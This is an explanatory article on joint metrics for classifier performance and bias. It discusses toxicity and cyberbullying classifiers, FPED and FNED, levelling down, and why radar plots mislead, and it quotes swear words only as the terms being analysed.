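# Can one metric capture the trade-off between a classifier's performance and its debiasing?

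## Performance, bias and what a joint metric would have to do

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed set, such as "abusive" or "harmless". Most classifiers learn from labelled examples and pick up accidental patterns along with the useful ones. Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, traced one such pattern in a classifier of toxic comments in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). The model gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In its training data, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and the model had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

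Debiasing is any change to a classifier's data, training or outputs that aims to lower a bias metric. A bias metric measures how much the classifier's behaviour differs between groups of people, or between texts with and without certain words. A debiased classifier still has to do its task, so researchers also report a performance metric, which measures how well it does. The field has no generally accepted joint metric, a single number that ranks models or methods on performance and bias together. In *ID-XCB*, a study of how swear words mislead cyberbullying detectors, Yi and Zubiaga (2024) examined the two kinds of score side by side "given the lack of a joint metric". *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) still takes this approach, with five performance metrics and three bias metrics, which make fifteen pairs to inspect.

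### Counting errors

Suppose a website tests a classifier on 1,000 comments, 200 of which human readers judged abusive. A "positive" is a comment the classifier flags as abusive, and the table of outcomes is called the classifier's confusion matrix.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive (200) | 160 true positives (TP) | 40 false negatives (FN) |
| Harmless (800) | 80 false positives (FP) | 720 true negatives (TN) |

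The usual metrics are ratios of these four cells:

- Accuracy, the share of all comments with the correct label: (160 + 720) / 1,000 = 0.88.
- Precision, the share of flagged comments that are abusive: 160 / 240 = 0.67.
- Recall, or the true positive rate, the share of abusive comments that the classifier flags: 160 / 200 = 0.80.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 320 / 440 = 0.73.
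- False positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless comments that it flags: 80 / 800 = 0.10.
- False negative rate (FNR), the share of abusive comments that it misses: 40 / 200 = 0.20.

Each ratio can mislead. A classifier that flags nothing would reach an accuracy of 0.80 here because most comments are harmless. F1 ignores true negatives, so if the classifier correctly passed 10,000 more harmless comments, accuracy would rise to 0.99 while F1 stayed at 0.73. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) recommend the MCC, which uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. It is the correlation between true and predicted labels, and it ranges from −1 to +1, with an average of 0 for random guessing. The classifier in this example has an MCC of 0.66.

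Many classifiers produce a score first and flag every example whose score exceeds a threshold, so each threshold gives a different confusion matrix. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures performance without requiring a choice of threshold. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, explain AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, object that AUC gives credit for thresholds with poor results and leaves out precision.

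### Splitting the errors by word or group

Now divide the same 1,000 comments by whether they contain the word "gay", the word "Christian", or neither.

| Comments containing | Abusive: flagged / missed | Harmless: flagged / passed | FPR | FNR | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 36 / 4 | 48 / 112 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| "Christian" | 28 / 12 | 8 / 152 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| neither | 96 / 24 | 24 / 456 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
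| All | 160 / 40 | 80 / 720 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The false positive rate difference (FPRD) of a term is the absolute difference between the FPR on comments containing it and the overall FPR. For "gay" it is 0.20 and for "Christian" 0.05. Dixon and colleagues sum these differences over all terms to get the false positive equality difference, FPED = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|, which here equals 0.25. The same sum for false negatives, FNED, is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Each sum is zero when every term's error rate equals the corresponding overall rate.

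Another family of definitions compares groups with one another. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, discuss three of them. Demographic parity requires the classifier to give each group the positive label at the same rate, but in the example the rates are 0.42 and 0.18. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, which are 0.90 and 0.70 in the example. Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, and the example meets neither condition, since its false positive rates are 0.30 and 0.05. Hardt and colleagues had cases like lending in mind, where people want the positive label. On a comment site, people want to avoid it, so the natural counterpart of equal opportunity is an equal false positive rate.

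The choice of definition matters a good deal. In the comments that Borkan and colleagues collected, human raters judged 28% of those mentioning homosexuality toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. A classifier that matched every one of the raters' judgements would flag comments at those same rates, so it would satisfy equalised odds but violate demographic parity. Demographic parity also permits a lender to accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group, which is one reason Hardt and colleagues reject it.

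### Debiasing before, during and after training

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys 341 publications on debiasing for tabular data. Of these, 123 cover methods that change the training data, 212 cover methods that change the training process, and 56 cover methods that work on a trained model. Some publications cover more than one type.

To reduce bias, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be non-toxic, to 127,820 training comments. They chose the passages so that, at each comment length, the share of toxic examples for each affected term matched the share in the whole dataset. FPED fell from 74.13 to 52.94, while AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. Adding the same number of random passages left FPED slightly higher, at 77.72, so the reduction came from the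 balancing rather than the extra text.

During training, the developer can add a bias penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Another common technique is adversarial training, in which a second model learns to predict a person's group from the classifier's internal representation while the classifier learns to prevent this.

After training, the developer can adjust the model's outputs without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues keep or flip each predicted label with a probability that depends on the label and the group, and they choose the probabilities that minimise the expected loss from errors under equalised odds. In the two-term example, the classifier flags 48 harmless comments with "gay" and only 36 abusive ones. If a wrongful flag and a missed abusive comment count equally, the method therefore flags no comments with either term. It returns a useful classifier,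 with an FPR of about 0.25 and an FNR of about 0.24 for both terms, only when a miss counts more than one and a third times as much as a wrongful flag.

Most debiasing methods have a trade-off setting, a value that can be adjusted to trade performance for lower bias. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) gives examples from before, during and after training: how far to move the training data towards a balanced distribution, how strongly to weight an added loss term, and how many rounds of correction to run on a finished model. In *fairlib* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2022), a software library for comparing debiasing methods, a setting of zero gives the ordinary model. Such a method therefore produces a family of classifiers, one for each value of its setting.

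### Two classifiers and no winner

Suppose a hypothetical classifier A has an F1 of 0.86 and a gap of 0.20 between the false positive rates of two groups, while classifier B has an F1 of 0.80 and a gap of 0.05. B gives up 0.06 of F1 to remove 0.15 of the gap. Whether that makes B the better choice depends on how much F1 a smaller gap is worth, which is a judgment that further measurement of the classifiers can't settle. The break-even rate is 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4, so B is preferable only for someone willing to give up more than 0.04 of F1 to shrink the gap by 0.10. Scores that combine performance and bias for a single model build in such a rate, whether or not it is stated.

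"Which is better?" can also mean several things, and people ask a joint metric to do at least three different jobs.

One purpose of a joint metric is to rank individual models. A website that must choose between two finished classifiers needs to know which is better, and doesn't need to compare the methods that produced them.

Another task for a joint metric is to rank debiasing methods over all their settings. If models A and B came from different methods, comparing them may reflect little more than the settings each developer happened to choose. Han and colleagues therefore treat choosing one model from a method as a separate problem from comparing methods.

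A joint metric's remaining job is to serve as a training objective. Training usually adjusts a model in small steps, so it needs a quantity that changes smoothly with them. F1 and FPR change only when a comment crosses the threshold, and then they jump. Yi and Zubiaga build their bias penalty from error rate differences, so they had to use a technique for constraints without usable derivatives. A metric used as a training objective also does not compare methods impartially. *MIFair* (2026), which bases its penalty on mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, warns that evaluating competing methods under a single framework favours that framework.

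### Four requirements

For performance metrics alone, *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, 2022) lists the properties a good measure should have and proves which measures have them. It also proves that two of the properties are incompatible, so a reasonable list can still be impossible to satisfy in full. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) separates such structural properties from the requirements of the particular problem, and a joint metric has to account for both.

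A joint metric should respect dominance. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Models that no other available model dominates form the Pareto front. A classifier C with an F1 of 0.79 and a gap of 0.06 is worse than B on both metrics, and a joint metric that placed C above B would be defective regardless of anyone's values. This requirement extends what Gösgens and colleagues call monotonicity, by which correcting a wrong label must improve the score. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) requires only that the correction not lower the score.

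Dominance depends on which metrics are compared, however. In the comment example, suppose the false positives among comments with "Christian" rise from 8 to 48 and nothing else changes. This benefits nobody, but the FPR gap between the two terms falls from 0.25 to zero while F1 drops from 0.73 to 0.67, so neither version dominates on those two metrics. The original does dominate when the error rates for each term are compared separately. FPED rises from 0.25 to 0.30, because the overall FPR is now 0.15 and the FPR for each term is 0.15 above it. Real methods can also shift harm between groups. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that debiasing on tabular data often benefits the unprivileged group while significantly harming the privileged one.

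A joint metric should not reward useless classifiers. Hardt and colleagues note that a constant classifier, one that gives every input the same label, trivially satisfies equalised odds. In the example, flagging nothing brings FPED and FNED to zero and keeps accuracy at 0.80. F1 penalises this classifier, but it rewards random guessing that flags more comments. Flagging a random tenth of the comments gives an F1 of about 0.13, and flagging a random half gives about 0.29. Gösgens and colleagues require a constant baseline, meaning the same expected score for all random guessing. The MCC meets this requirement, but F1 and accuracy do not.

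A joint metric's ranking of classifiers should not depend on the arbitrary scales of its components. F1 cannot exceed 1, but FPED grows with the number of terms in the sum. Each term can add at most 1, so one model tested on the 51 terms of Dixon and colleagues cannot score above 51. Their reported 74.13 probably sums over the ten times they trained each model; on that reading, the average difference per term fell from about 0.15 to about 0.10 (own calculation). Averaging over the terms instead of adding them divides FPED by 51 without changing the classifier. Any formula that subtracts bias from performance at a fixed rate would then give the same bias 51 times less weight. Han and colleagues advise normalising the two scales before measuring distances between them.

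Finally, the value judgements in a joint metric should be explicit. The obvious one is how much F1 to give up for a given reduction in the gap, but the choice of bias metric can by itself determine which method ranks best. *FairRF* (2026) compared debiasing methods on several pairs of metrics. One method did best when bias was measured by the gap in demographic parity, another did best when it was measured by the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and none was clearly best on equal opportunity.

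Borkan and colleagues go further and warn that any single metric of bias is likely to hide essential information. In an early version of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier, AUC was 0.98 among comments containing "homosexual". When they compared harmless comments containing the word with toxic comments that lacked it, AUC was only 0.43, so the harmless comment got the higher toxicity score more often than not. A later version raised the second AUC from 0.43 to 0.91 but the first only from 0.98 to 1.00, so a joint metric built on the first would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

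## How a bias score can improve while the classifier gets worse

A constant classifier satisfies equalised odds. Nobody would set out to build one, but in one of the results tables for ID-XCB, the study in which Yi and Zubiaga noted the lack of a joint metric, the least biased model has almost exactly the scores of a constant classifier.

### Swear words and cyberbullying

Cyberbullying is repeated aggression, so Yi and Zubiaga classify whole sessions rather than single messages. The survey *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026) explains that a session in the Instagram data is a post together with its comments. The data include 2,218 sessions from Instagram and 970 from Vine, an app for six-second videos. The average session has about 72 comments. A session counts as cyberbullying if at least three people labelled it so, according to *Improving Cyberbully Detection with User Interaction*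 (2020). By this rule, 29% of the Instagram sessions and 30% of the Vine sessions count as cyberbullying.

The creators of both datasets looked for sessions with toxic words, because bullying is otherwise hard to find, so swear words occur in all of the bullying sessions and in 97% to 98% of the others. The presence of a swear word is therefore almost useless for classifying a session, but a classifier can still learn to react to particular words. Yi and Zubiaga find the swear words with a lexicon of 535 entries and compute FPED and FNED over them. Both metrics are well above 1 because they are sums over many different swear words, 253 in the Instagram data and 207 in the Vine data.

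ID-XCB trains a classifier with three losses. The first pulls together the model's representations of a session and of a copy with the swear words masked. The second is the ordinary classification loss, computed on the average of the two representations. The third is the sum of FPED and FNED on separate validation sessions, multiplied by a constraint weight. When Yi and Zubiaga removed the third loss, FPED on Instagram rose from 3.9 to 23 and F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.85.

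They built ID-XCB on BERT and RoBERTa, pre-trained language models from 2018 and 2019, and compared it with the plain models and two earlier debiasing methods. Models prefixed "De" use the reinforcement learning method from *Mitigating Bias in Session-based Cyberbullying Detection*. Those prefixed "FC" use the fairness constraints from *Cyberbullying Detection with Fairness Constraints* (Gencoglu, 2020), which penalise a model during training whenever a group's FPR or FNR differs too much from the overall rate.

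For the first set of results, Yi and Zubiaga trained and tested on the same platform and averaged the scores over five random splits, each using 80% of the sessions for training.

| Model | Instagram: F1 | FPED | FNED | Vine: F1 | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | 8.86 | 27.4 | 0.77 | 5.73 | 18 |
| RoBERTa | 0.86 | 6.81 | 23 | 0.85 | 4.66 | 16.99 |
| De-BERT | 0.84 | 14 | 20 | 0.74 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
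| De-RoBERTa | 0.87 | 3.2 | 13 | 0.76 | 6.58 | 14.1 |
| FC-BERT | 0.75 | 5.05 | 16.4 | 0.66 | 16 | 17 |
| FC-RoBERTa | 0.81 | 15.2 | 16.1 | 0.79 | 8.1 | 13 |
| ID-XCB (BERT) | 0.86 | 6.7 | 16.3 | 0.83 | 3 | 17.1 |
| ID-XCB (RoBERTa) | 0.89 | 3.9 | 15.6 | 0.89 | 1.51 | 11.73 |

Almost any reader could interpret this table without a joint metric. On Instagram, ID-XCB with RoBERTa dominates every other model except De-RoBERTa, which has less bias and an F1 only 0.02 lower. On Vine, it dominates every model except De-BERT, whose only advantage is a 0.33 lower FNED.

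### The same models on the other platform

The picture changes when the models face a platform they have not seen in training.

| Model | Instagram to Vine: F1 | FPED | FNED | Vine to Instagram: F1 | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.54 | 4 | 18 | 0.70 | 24 | 37 |
| RoBERTa | 0.70 | 28.3 | 31.9 | 0.71 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| De-BERT | 0.64 | 14 | 30 | 0.64 | 31 | 30 |
| De-RoBERTa | 0.62 | 32 | 27 | 0.61 | 12 | 15 |
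| FC-BERT | 0.41 | 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 13.6 | 3.5 |
| FC-RoBERTa | 0.57 | 7.2 | 10.9 | 0.41 | 5 | 16 |
| ID-XCB (BERT) | 0.73 | 23 | 31 | 0.74 | 20 | 34 |
| ID-XCB (RoBERTa) | 0.76 | 20.3 | 17.4 | 0.81 | 23 | 35 |

In the Instagram-to-Vine test, FC-BERT has the worst F1 and the lowest value on both bias metrics, and the three models with the lowest F1 also have the three lowest FPED values. ID-XCB with RoBERTa has the best F1 but dominates only three of the seven competing models. Yi and Zubiaga write in the abstract of the version published in 2025 that ID-XCB "consistently outperforms" other debiasing methods on both performance and bias, but in the 2024 cross-platform table it does so only on F1.

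A joint metric that subtracts bias from F1 at a fixed rate could easily rank FC-BERT first. FC-BERT's F1 is 0.35 lower than that of ID-XCB with RoBERTa, but the sum of its FPED and FNED is 34.7 lower. The metric therefore ranks FC-BERT above ID-XCB if it subtracts more than about 0.01 from F1 for each point of summed bias (own calculation).

Yi and Zubiaga noticed this pattern. They explain that the differences between the error rates in the whole dataset and those in the sessions with a given swear word can be small when both sets of rates are very large.

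### What a constant classifier would score

The extreme case takes two lines to prove:

- If a classifier flags nothing, then FPR = FPR_w = 0 and FNR = FNR_w = 1 for every word w.
- If it flags everything, then FPR = FPR_w = 1 and FNR = FNR_w = 0 for every word w.

Either way, every difference is zero, so FPED and FNED are also zero. Flagging sessions at random gives nearly the same result, because the expected error rates are then equal for all words and the measured rates differ only by chance.

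FC-BERT's performance scores suggest it was near this extreme. About 69% of the Vine sessions are negative, so a classifier that labelled every session "not bullying" would score as follows (own calculation).

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not bullying" class | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| "Bullying" class | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two classes | 0.345 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| FC-BERT, as reported | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

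A classifier that labelled every session "bullying" would have an average F1 of only 0.24, so it does not match.

The comparison assumes that the reported scores are macro averages, which give both classes equal weight. Yi and Zubiaga call their F1 a micro average, but a micro average over both classes would make precision, recall and F1 identical, and theirs differ. The scores also don't appear to be for the bullying class alone. The F1 of a single class always lies between its precision and its recall, but from Vine to Instagram, FC-BERT has a precision of 0.63, a recall of 0.53 and an F1 of 0.31.

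The conclusion that FC-BERT gave nearly every Vine session the same label is an inference from these figures. A strictly constant classifier would have an FPED of zero, but FC-BERT's is 3. A classifier that caught no bullying and wrongly flagged a single harmless session could explain the difference. If the test set is a fifth of the Vine data, with 134 harmless sessions and 150 different swear words, each swear word missing from the flagged session adds 1/134 to FPED, or about 1.1 in total. A word that appears in that session and in no other harmless one adds 0.99. With two such words, FPED reaches 3.1, while FNED stays at zero and the three performance scores barely change (own calculation). The published averages are not enough to confirm this explanation.

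Gencoglu had warned that constraints that are too tight may make training settle on a model that makes the same prediction for every input. Gencoglu also notes that training converges less easily as the number of constraints grows, and used only two to five groups in each experiment, far fewer than the number of swear words here.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) found a more recent, similar case in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. They asked models whether a face was visible in a photograph, which was true of 33% of the images. CLIP-SFID, a debiased version of the image-and-text model CLIP, had an accuracy of 33.3%, about what a model would get by answering "yes" every time. Its equalised odds score was 99.75 on a scale where higher means fairer, the best of the ten models tested. But it had the largest accuracy gap between men and women, at 7.4 percentage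 points. A classifier that always gives the same answer has the same false positive and false negative rates for every group, but its accuracy still differs between groups whenever the share of positives does.

### Levelling down

A classifier's bias score can improve misleadingly even if the classifier does not become useless. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes levelling down, in which a gap closes because the better-served group is served worse, with no benefit to the other group. Its example is a lung cancer prediction system with lower recall for Black patients than for white patients.

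Suppose that each group has 100 patients who will develop cancer, and that the system identifies 90 of the white patients and 70 of the Black patients. The developers first lower the threshold for Black patients until the system identifies 80 of them. This causes more false alarms, but ten more people get early care, and the gap in recall falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The developers then relabel ten of the 90 white patients from high risk to low risk. This closes the gap, but its only effect on patients is that the system misses ten more cancers. By the standard of equal opportunity, the two steps are equally large improvements, because each reduces the gap by 0.10.

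Debiasing methods tend towards this result because requiring equal recall doesn't set how high recall must be. Recall of 0.90 for both groups meets the requirement, and so does 0.50. A developer who wants equal recall with as little loss of accuracy as possible will change the predictions the model is least sure about, since changing these reduces accuracy least, and both groups have such cases. This often raises recall in one group and lowers it in the other. Raising the worse-served group's recall to match the other's would mean changing predictions in which the model has more confidence. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that the usual way of reporting results hides the drop in recall, because it gives only the difference between the two groups.

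On real data, a classifier can get worse for every group while its bias score improves. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *Debiasing by obfuscating with 007-classifiers promotes fairness in multi-community settings*, tested classifiers of toxic tweets on African American, Hispanic, Asian and White users, whom they assigned to groups with a model that estimates dialect. One existing method, preferential sampling, removes some training examples and duplicates others. On one dataset, it cut the gap in FPR between the three minority groups and White users by 59.8%, from 0.112 to 0.045. But the classifier also flagged more harmless tweets as toxic, with the FPR rising from 0.095 to about 0.31 for White users and from 0.207 to about 0.35 on average for the minority groups.

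This seems to be more common in some kinds of data than in others. Earlier studies of images and text found that debiasing could lower performance for all groups, or for the best-served group without helping the worst-served. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect in tabular data, such as records used to predict income or credit risk. They applied eight debiasing methods to tasks built from five datasets and four types of model, and repeated each run 20 times. The 32 tasks with a single sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, gave 256 combinations of method and task. The table shows the share of combinations in which a group's rate rose or fell by a statistically significant amount. In these tasks, the positive label is the favourable one, such as good credit.

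| | Privileged group: rose / fell | Unprivileged group: rose / fell |
|---|---|---|
| Share given the positive label | 7% / 52% | 64% / 3% |
| True positive rate | 7% / 51% | 55% / 4% |
| False positive rate | 7% / 46% | 61% / 3% |

Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off because one group's gains accompany the other's losses. Both the gains and the losses tended to be larger when the bias metrics improved more, but they do not cancel out exactly. Fair-SMOTE, which adds synthetic training examples, raised the true positive rate of the unprivileged group by 0.081 on average and lowered that of the privileged group by 0.035.

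They then tried to avoid the losses. MirrorFair, by their account the strongest of the eight methods, adjusts predictions for everyone, so they made a variant that adjusts them only for the unprivileged group. Compared with the original, the variant raised the privileged group's true positive rate in 16 of the 32 tasks and lowered it in one. The unprivileged group's rate was statistically unchanged in 31 tasks. F1 was higher in seven tasks and lower in three. Yet because the variant left the privileged group's predictions alone, its demographic parity gap was larger in 16 tasks and smaller in only one.

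The variant gives out slightly more positive labels overall than MirrorFair does, with an increase of 0.033 over the original models compared with 0.023. The group rates do not show this difference, which is a drawback for a lender with a fixed budget.

### Accepting only debiasing that harms no group

One response is to make the absence of harm a condition rather than one more quantity to trade. Shrestha and Srinivasan accept a debiasing run as "viable" only if it meets three requirements:

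- The gap in FPR between minority and majority groups shrinks by at least 4%.
- The average FPR does not rise for the minority groups, for the majority groups or for all groups together.
- F1 falls by no more than 5% for any of the three.

Existing methods were run 23 times on a small neural network, with three datasets of tweets and several choices of which minority group to favour. Sixteen runs reduced the gap by enough. Five of those also avoided any rise in the false positive rate, and only one of the five met the F1 requirement as well.

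The F1 requirement matters because FPR alone can be misleading. In one rejected run, the FPR gap between minority and majority groups shrank by 95%, with the FPR falling from 0.32 to about 0.02 for the minority groups and from 0.13 to about 0.01 for the majority groups. But the classifier had largely stopped flagging tweets, harmless or not, and its F1 for the minority groups dropped from 0.65 to about 0.40.

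Shrestha and Srinivasan's own method takes harmless tweets that the classifier wrongly flags and swaps words in each until a second classifier no longer flags it. It then adds the altered tweets to the training data as harmless examples. All 12 runs of this method on the small network were viable, as were 48 of the 60 runs across that network and four larger language models. The reductions in bias were modest, at 6% to 14% on the small network.

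The condition is less strict than its purpose suggests. It averages over the majority groups and over the minority groups, so a fall in the FPR for White users could hide a rise for Asian users in the datasets where both count as majority. The 5% allowance for F1 also permits some harm. Tan and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which no group's expected loss may exceed its loss under an ordinary model trained without debiasing. They also tune that ordinary model carefully, because a poor one would make their definition easy to meet.

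A debiasing method can meet even a strict condition on validation data and then fail it on test data. Tan and colleagues compared accuracy by group on seven image datasets. On the validation data used to choose models, DFR improved accuracy for both groups on all seven datasets, but on test data it did so on only two. RandAugment, which randomly distorts training images and was not designed to reduce bias, improved accuracy for both groups on all seven datasets in both validation and test data.

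The condition does not rank the methods that pass it. For example, two versions of Shrestha and Srinivasan's method were viable on the same dataset. One cut the gap by 13.7% and raised F1 for the majority groups by 3.8%, while the other cut the gap by 12.6% and raised that F1 by 5.5%.

The methods that fail also go unranked, and on tabular data that may be most of them. A method that cut the FPR for minority groups from 0.20 to 0.10 but raised it for the majority from 0.095 to 0.096 would fail, just like the preferential sampling run that made things worse for everyone. A website might reasonably want the first method and refuse the second.

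Tan and colleagues fill part of this gap by ranking models. They prefer models that improve accuracy for both groups, then models that help the worse-served group at the other's expense, and last models that harm both. Within the first category, they choose the model with the smallest difference in accuracy between the groups, which brings back the original problem. Suppose the ordinary model has accuracies of 80% and 90% for the two groups. One debiased model reaches 82% and 90.5%, and another reaches 88% and 97%. The second is far better for both groups, but they would choose the first because its accuracies differ by 8.5 points rather than 9.

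## Bias term by term: radar plots and averages

FPED and FNED add up the biases of all terms, so two models with the same total can be biased on different terms. A radar plot shows the bias on each term as a point on its own axis. The axes extend from a common centre, and lines join neighbouring points into a polygon. If the plotted value is FPRD, a small polygon means that the classifier wrongly flags texts containing each term about as often as it wrongly flags texts in general.

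Yi and Zubiaga drew radar plots for the cross-platform tests of ID-XCB. The axes were the words on which the plain model was most biased. They used the plots to check whether debiasing lowered these worst values without creating new biases, and concluded that it did.

The plots support only the first half of that conclusion. A word on which the plain model did well has no axis, so a new bias on that word would not appear. For the RoBERTa-based models, the totals over all words partly make up for this, since FPED fell in both cross-platform tests. For the BERT-based models, FPED rose from 4 to 23 in the Instagram-to-Vine test. One word can add at most 1 to FPED, so at least 18 words must have become more biased (own calculation).

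Yi and Zubiaga also report the FPRD of the plain model's five worst words on each platform, before and after debiasing.

| Platform | Word | Plain model | ID-XCB (RoBERTa) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | "piece of shit" | 0.929 | 0.449 | 52% |
| | the n-word | 0.929 | 0.135 | 85% |
| | "dickhead" | 0.929 | 0.706 | 24% |
| | "gash" | 0.929 | 0.049 | 95% |
| | "cunt" | 0.429 | 0.363 | 15% |
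| | Average | 0.829 | 0.340 | 59% |
| Vine | "cunt" | 0.900 | 0.242 | 73% |
| | "cum" | 0.500 | 0.026 | 95% |
| | "bitches" | 0.400 | 0.338 | 16% |
| | "boob" | 0.234 | 0.075 | 68% |
| | a homophobic slur | 0.234 | 0.214 | 9% |
| | Average | 0.454 | 0.179 | 61% |

All ten values fell, by 9% to 95% (own calculation). The baseline model is unclear, because Yi and Zubiaga label the same baseline figures BERT in one table and RoBERTa in another. If it was BERT, some of the improvement may come from the change of language model rather than the debiasing.

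### Area, order and crossing lines

Readers tend to compare polygons by size. With k axes and values r₁ to rₖ, the area is

½ · sin(360°/k) · (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + rₖr₁).

The polygon's area depends on the order of the axes because each value is multiplied by its neighbours. If a classifier has FPRDs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 on four words, the area is 0.50 in that order but only 0.18 if the high and low values alternate. A second classifier with an FPRD of 0.4 on every word has an area of 0.32 in any order, so it looks better than the first in one plot and worse in the other (own calculation). Feldman (2012), in *Filled Radar Charts Should not be Used to Compare Social Indicators*, objected to filled radar charts because moving the measures to different axes can reverse a ranking.

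The five debiased Instagram values can be arranged around the circle in 12 ways, and the area ranges from 0.17 to 0.31 depending on which is used. The table's order gives 0.18, close to the minimum. The area also exaggerates improvement because it grows with the square of the values. In the table's order, the area falls by 89% from the plain model to ID-XCB, while the average FPRD falls by 59% (own calculation).

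The axes of a radar plot have no neutral order. Each algorithm for ordering them maximises some idea of a good shape. *Evaluating Ordering Strategies of Star Glyph Axes* (2019) notes that finding the best order is NP-complete for star glyphs, a close relative of radar plots, so no known fast method always finds it. Ten axes already allow 181,440 different arrangements.

The order of the terms does not matter when one polygon lies entirely inside another, because the inner model is less biased on every plotted word. This is dominance applied to the terms. ID-XCB achieves it on all ten words in the table. When the lines cross, the plot does not rank the models, and crossing becomes more likely as terms are added. If each of two models had an independent 50% chance of being better on each word, the probability that one of them would be better on every word would be 1/16 for five words and 1/512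 for ten (own calculation).

In *Off the radar: here are some alternatives*, an article in the statistics magazine *Significance*, Alexandre Morin-Chassé points out that only the distance from the centre of a radar plot to each corner comes from the data. The sides, angles and area depend partly on the order of the categories. He suggests replacing the polygon with separate bars or "lollipops", thin bars topped with a dot. A bar chart of bias would also have room to show the number of texts behind each value, which matters a lot here.

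Neither kind of chart shows performance. On a radar plot, a constant classifier's polygon shrinks to a point at the centre, the best possible result.

### Rare words and lucky improvements

Four of the five Instagram words have the same FPRD, 0.929. The overall FPR was probably 0.071, and the classifier probably flagged every harmless session containing these words, since 1 − 0.071 = 0.929. The fifth word's FPRD, 0.429, fits if the classifier flagged half of the harmless sessions containing it, since 0.5 − 0.071 = 0.429. On Vine, an overall FPR of about 0.0996 reproduces all five values if the classifier flagged all, three fifths, half, a third and a third of the harmless sessions containing the five words, respectively.

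Such simple fractions suggest very small numbers of sessions. A fifth of the Instagram data contains about 315 harmless sessions, and an FPR of 0.071 means the classifier wrongly flagged about 22 of them. A word whose harmless sessions were all flagged therefore appears in at most about 22 harmless sessions, and perhaps in only one. The four words could all come from the same session. This is an inference from the published values, which do not include the counts.

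The most frequent swear words have much lower FPRDs. "Fuck" has an FPRD of 0.008 on Instagram and 0.007 on Vine, and "shit" has 0.040 on both. This is partly because the FPR of a word that occurs in most sessions is computed on largely the same sessions as the overall FPR, so the two rates are close. A word that occurs in a single harmless session can only have an FPR of 0 or 1.

In *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) study these jumps in small samples and count the cases in which a metric is undefined. A group of three test examples can produce 20 different confusion matrices, and FPR is undefined in four of them because the group has no negative examples. Anyone computing FPED must then decide whether to count a word with an undefined FPR as zero or leave it out. Briscoe and colleagues propose smoothing the counts of a small group with information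 from other groups. Suppose a word appears in one harmless session, which the classifier flags. Adding ten imaginary harmless sessions, flagged at the overall FPR of 0.071, lowers the word's FPR from 1 to 0.16 and its FPRD from 0.929 to 0.08 (own calculation).

The number of examples needed for evidence that a group is disadvantaged depends on the overall rate of unfavourable predictions. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) work this out for demographic parity at the usual 5% significance level in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If half of the population gets an unfavourable prediction, a group of ten needs at least nine before the difference counts as evidence of disadvantage. If 90% of the population gets one, a group needs at least 35 members, even if all of them get unfavourable predictions.

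The base rate for the swear words is low, so fewer sessions would be enough, but one is still too few. A classifier that ignored the words would flag a given harmless session with a probability of 0.071. Of 56 words that each appear in one harmless session of their own, about four would then have an FPRD of 0.929 by chance (own calculation).

Choosing the axes by the baseline's worst values makes improvement likely even without debiasing, because the baseline's worst words are partly those on which it was unlucky. Statisticians call a related effect the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes it for experiments with several treatments, where the effect of the treatment with the best estimated result tends to be overestimated.

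Suppose twenty words each appear in a different harmless session, and a classifier flags a random 10% of harmless sessions. About two words will have an FPRD of 0.9 and the rest 0.1. If a second classifier is just as random but makes different mistakes, the expected FPRD of those two words is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A plot of the first classifier's two worst words would show a fall from 0.9 to 0.18, although the expected average over all twenty words is 0.18 for both classifiers (own calculation). Real models trained on the same data share many of their mistakes, so the effect would be smaller.

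Chance probably doesn't explain all of ID-XCB's improvement. FPED covers every word, not just the worst ones, and ID-XCB's was 43% lower than plain RoBERTa's on Instagram and 68% lower on Vine. A cleaner test would choose the worst words on one set of sessions and compare the models on another. It would also plot the debiased model's own worst words to look for new biases.

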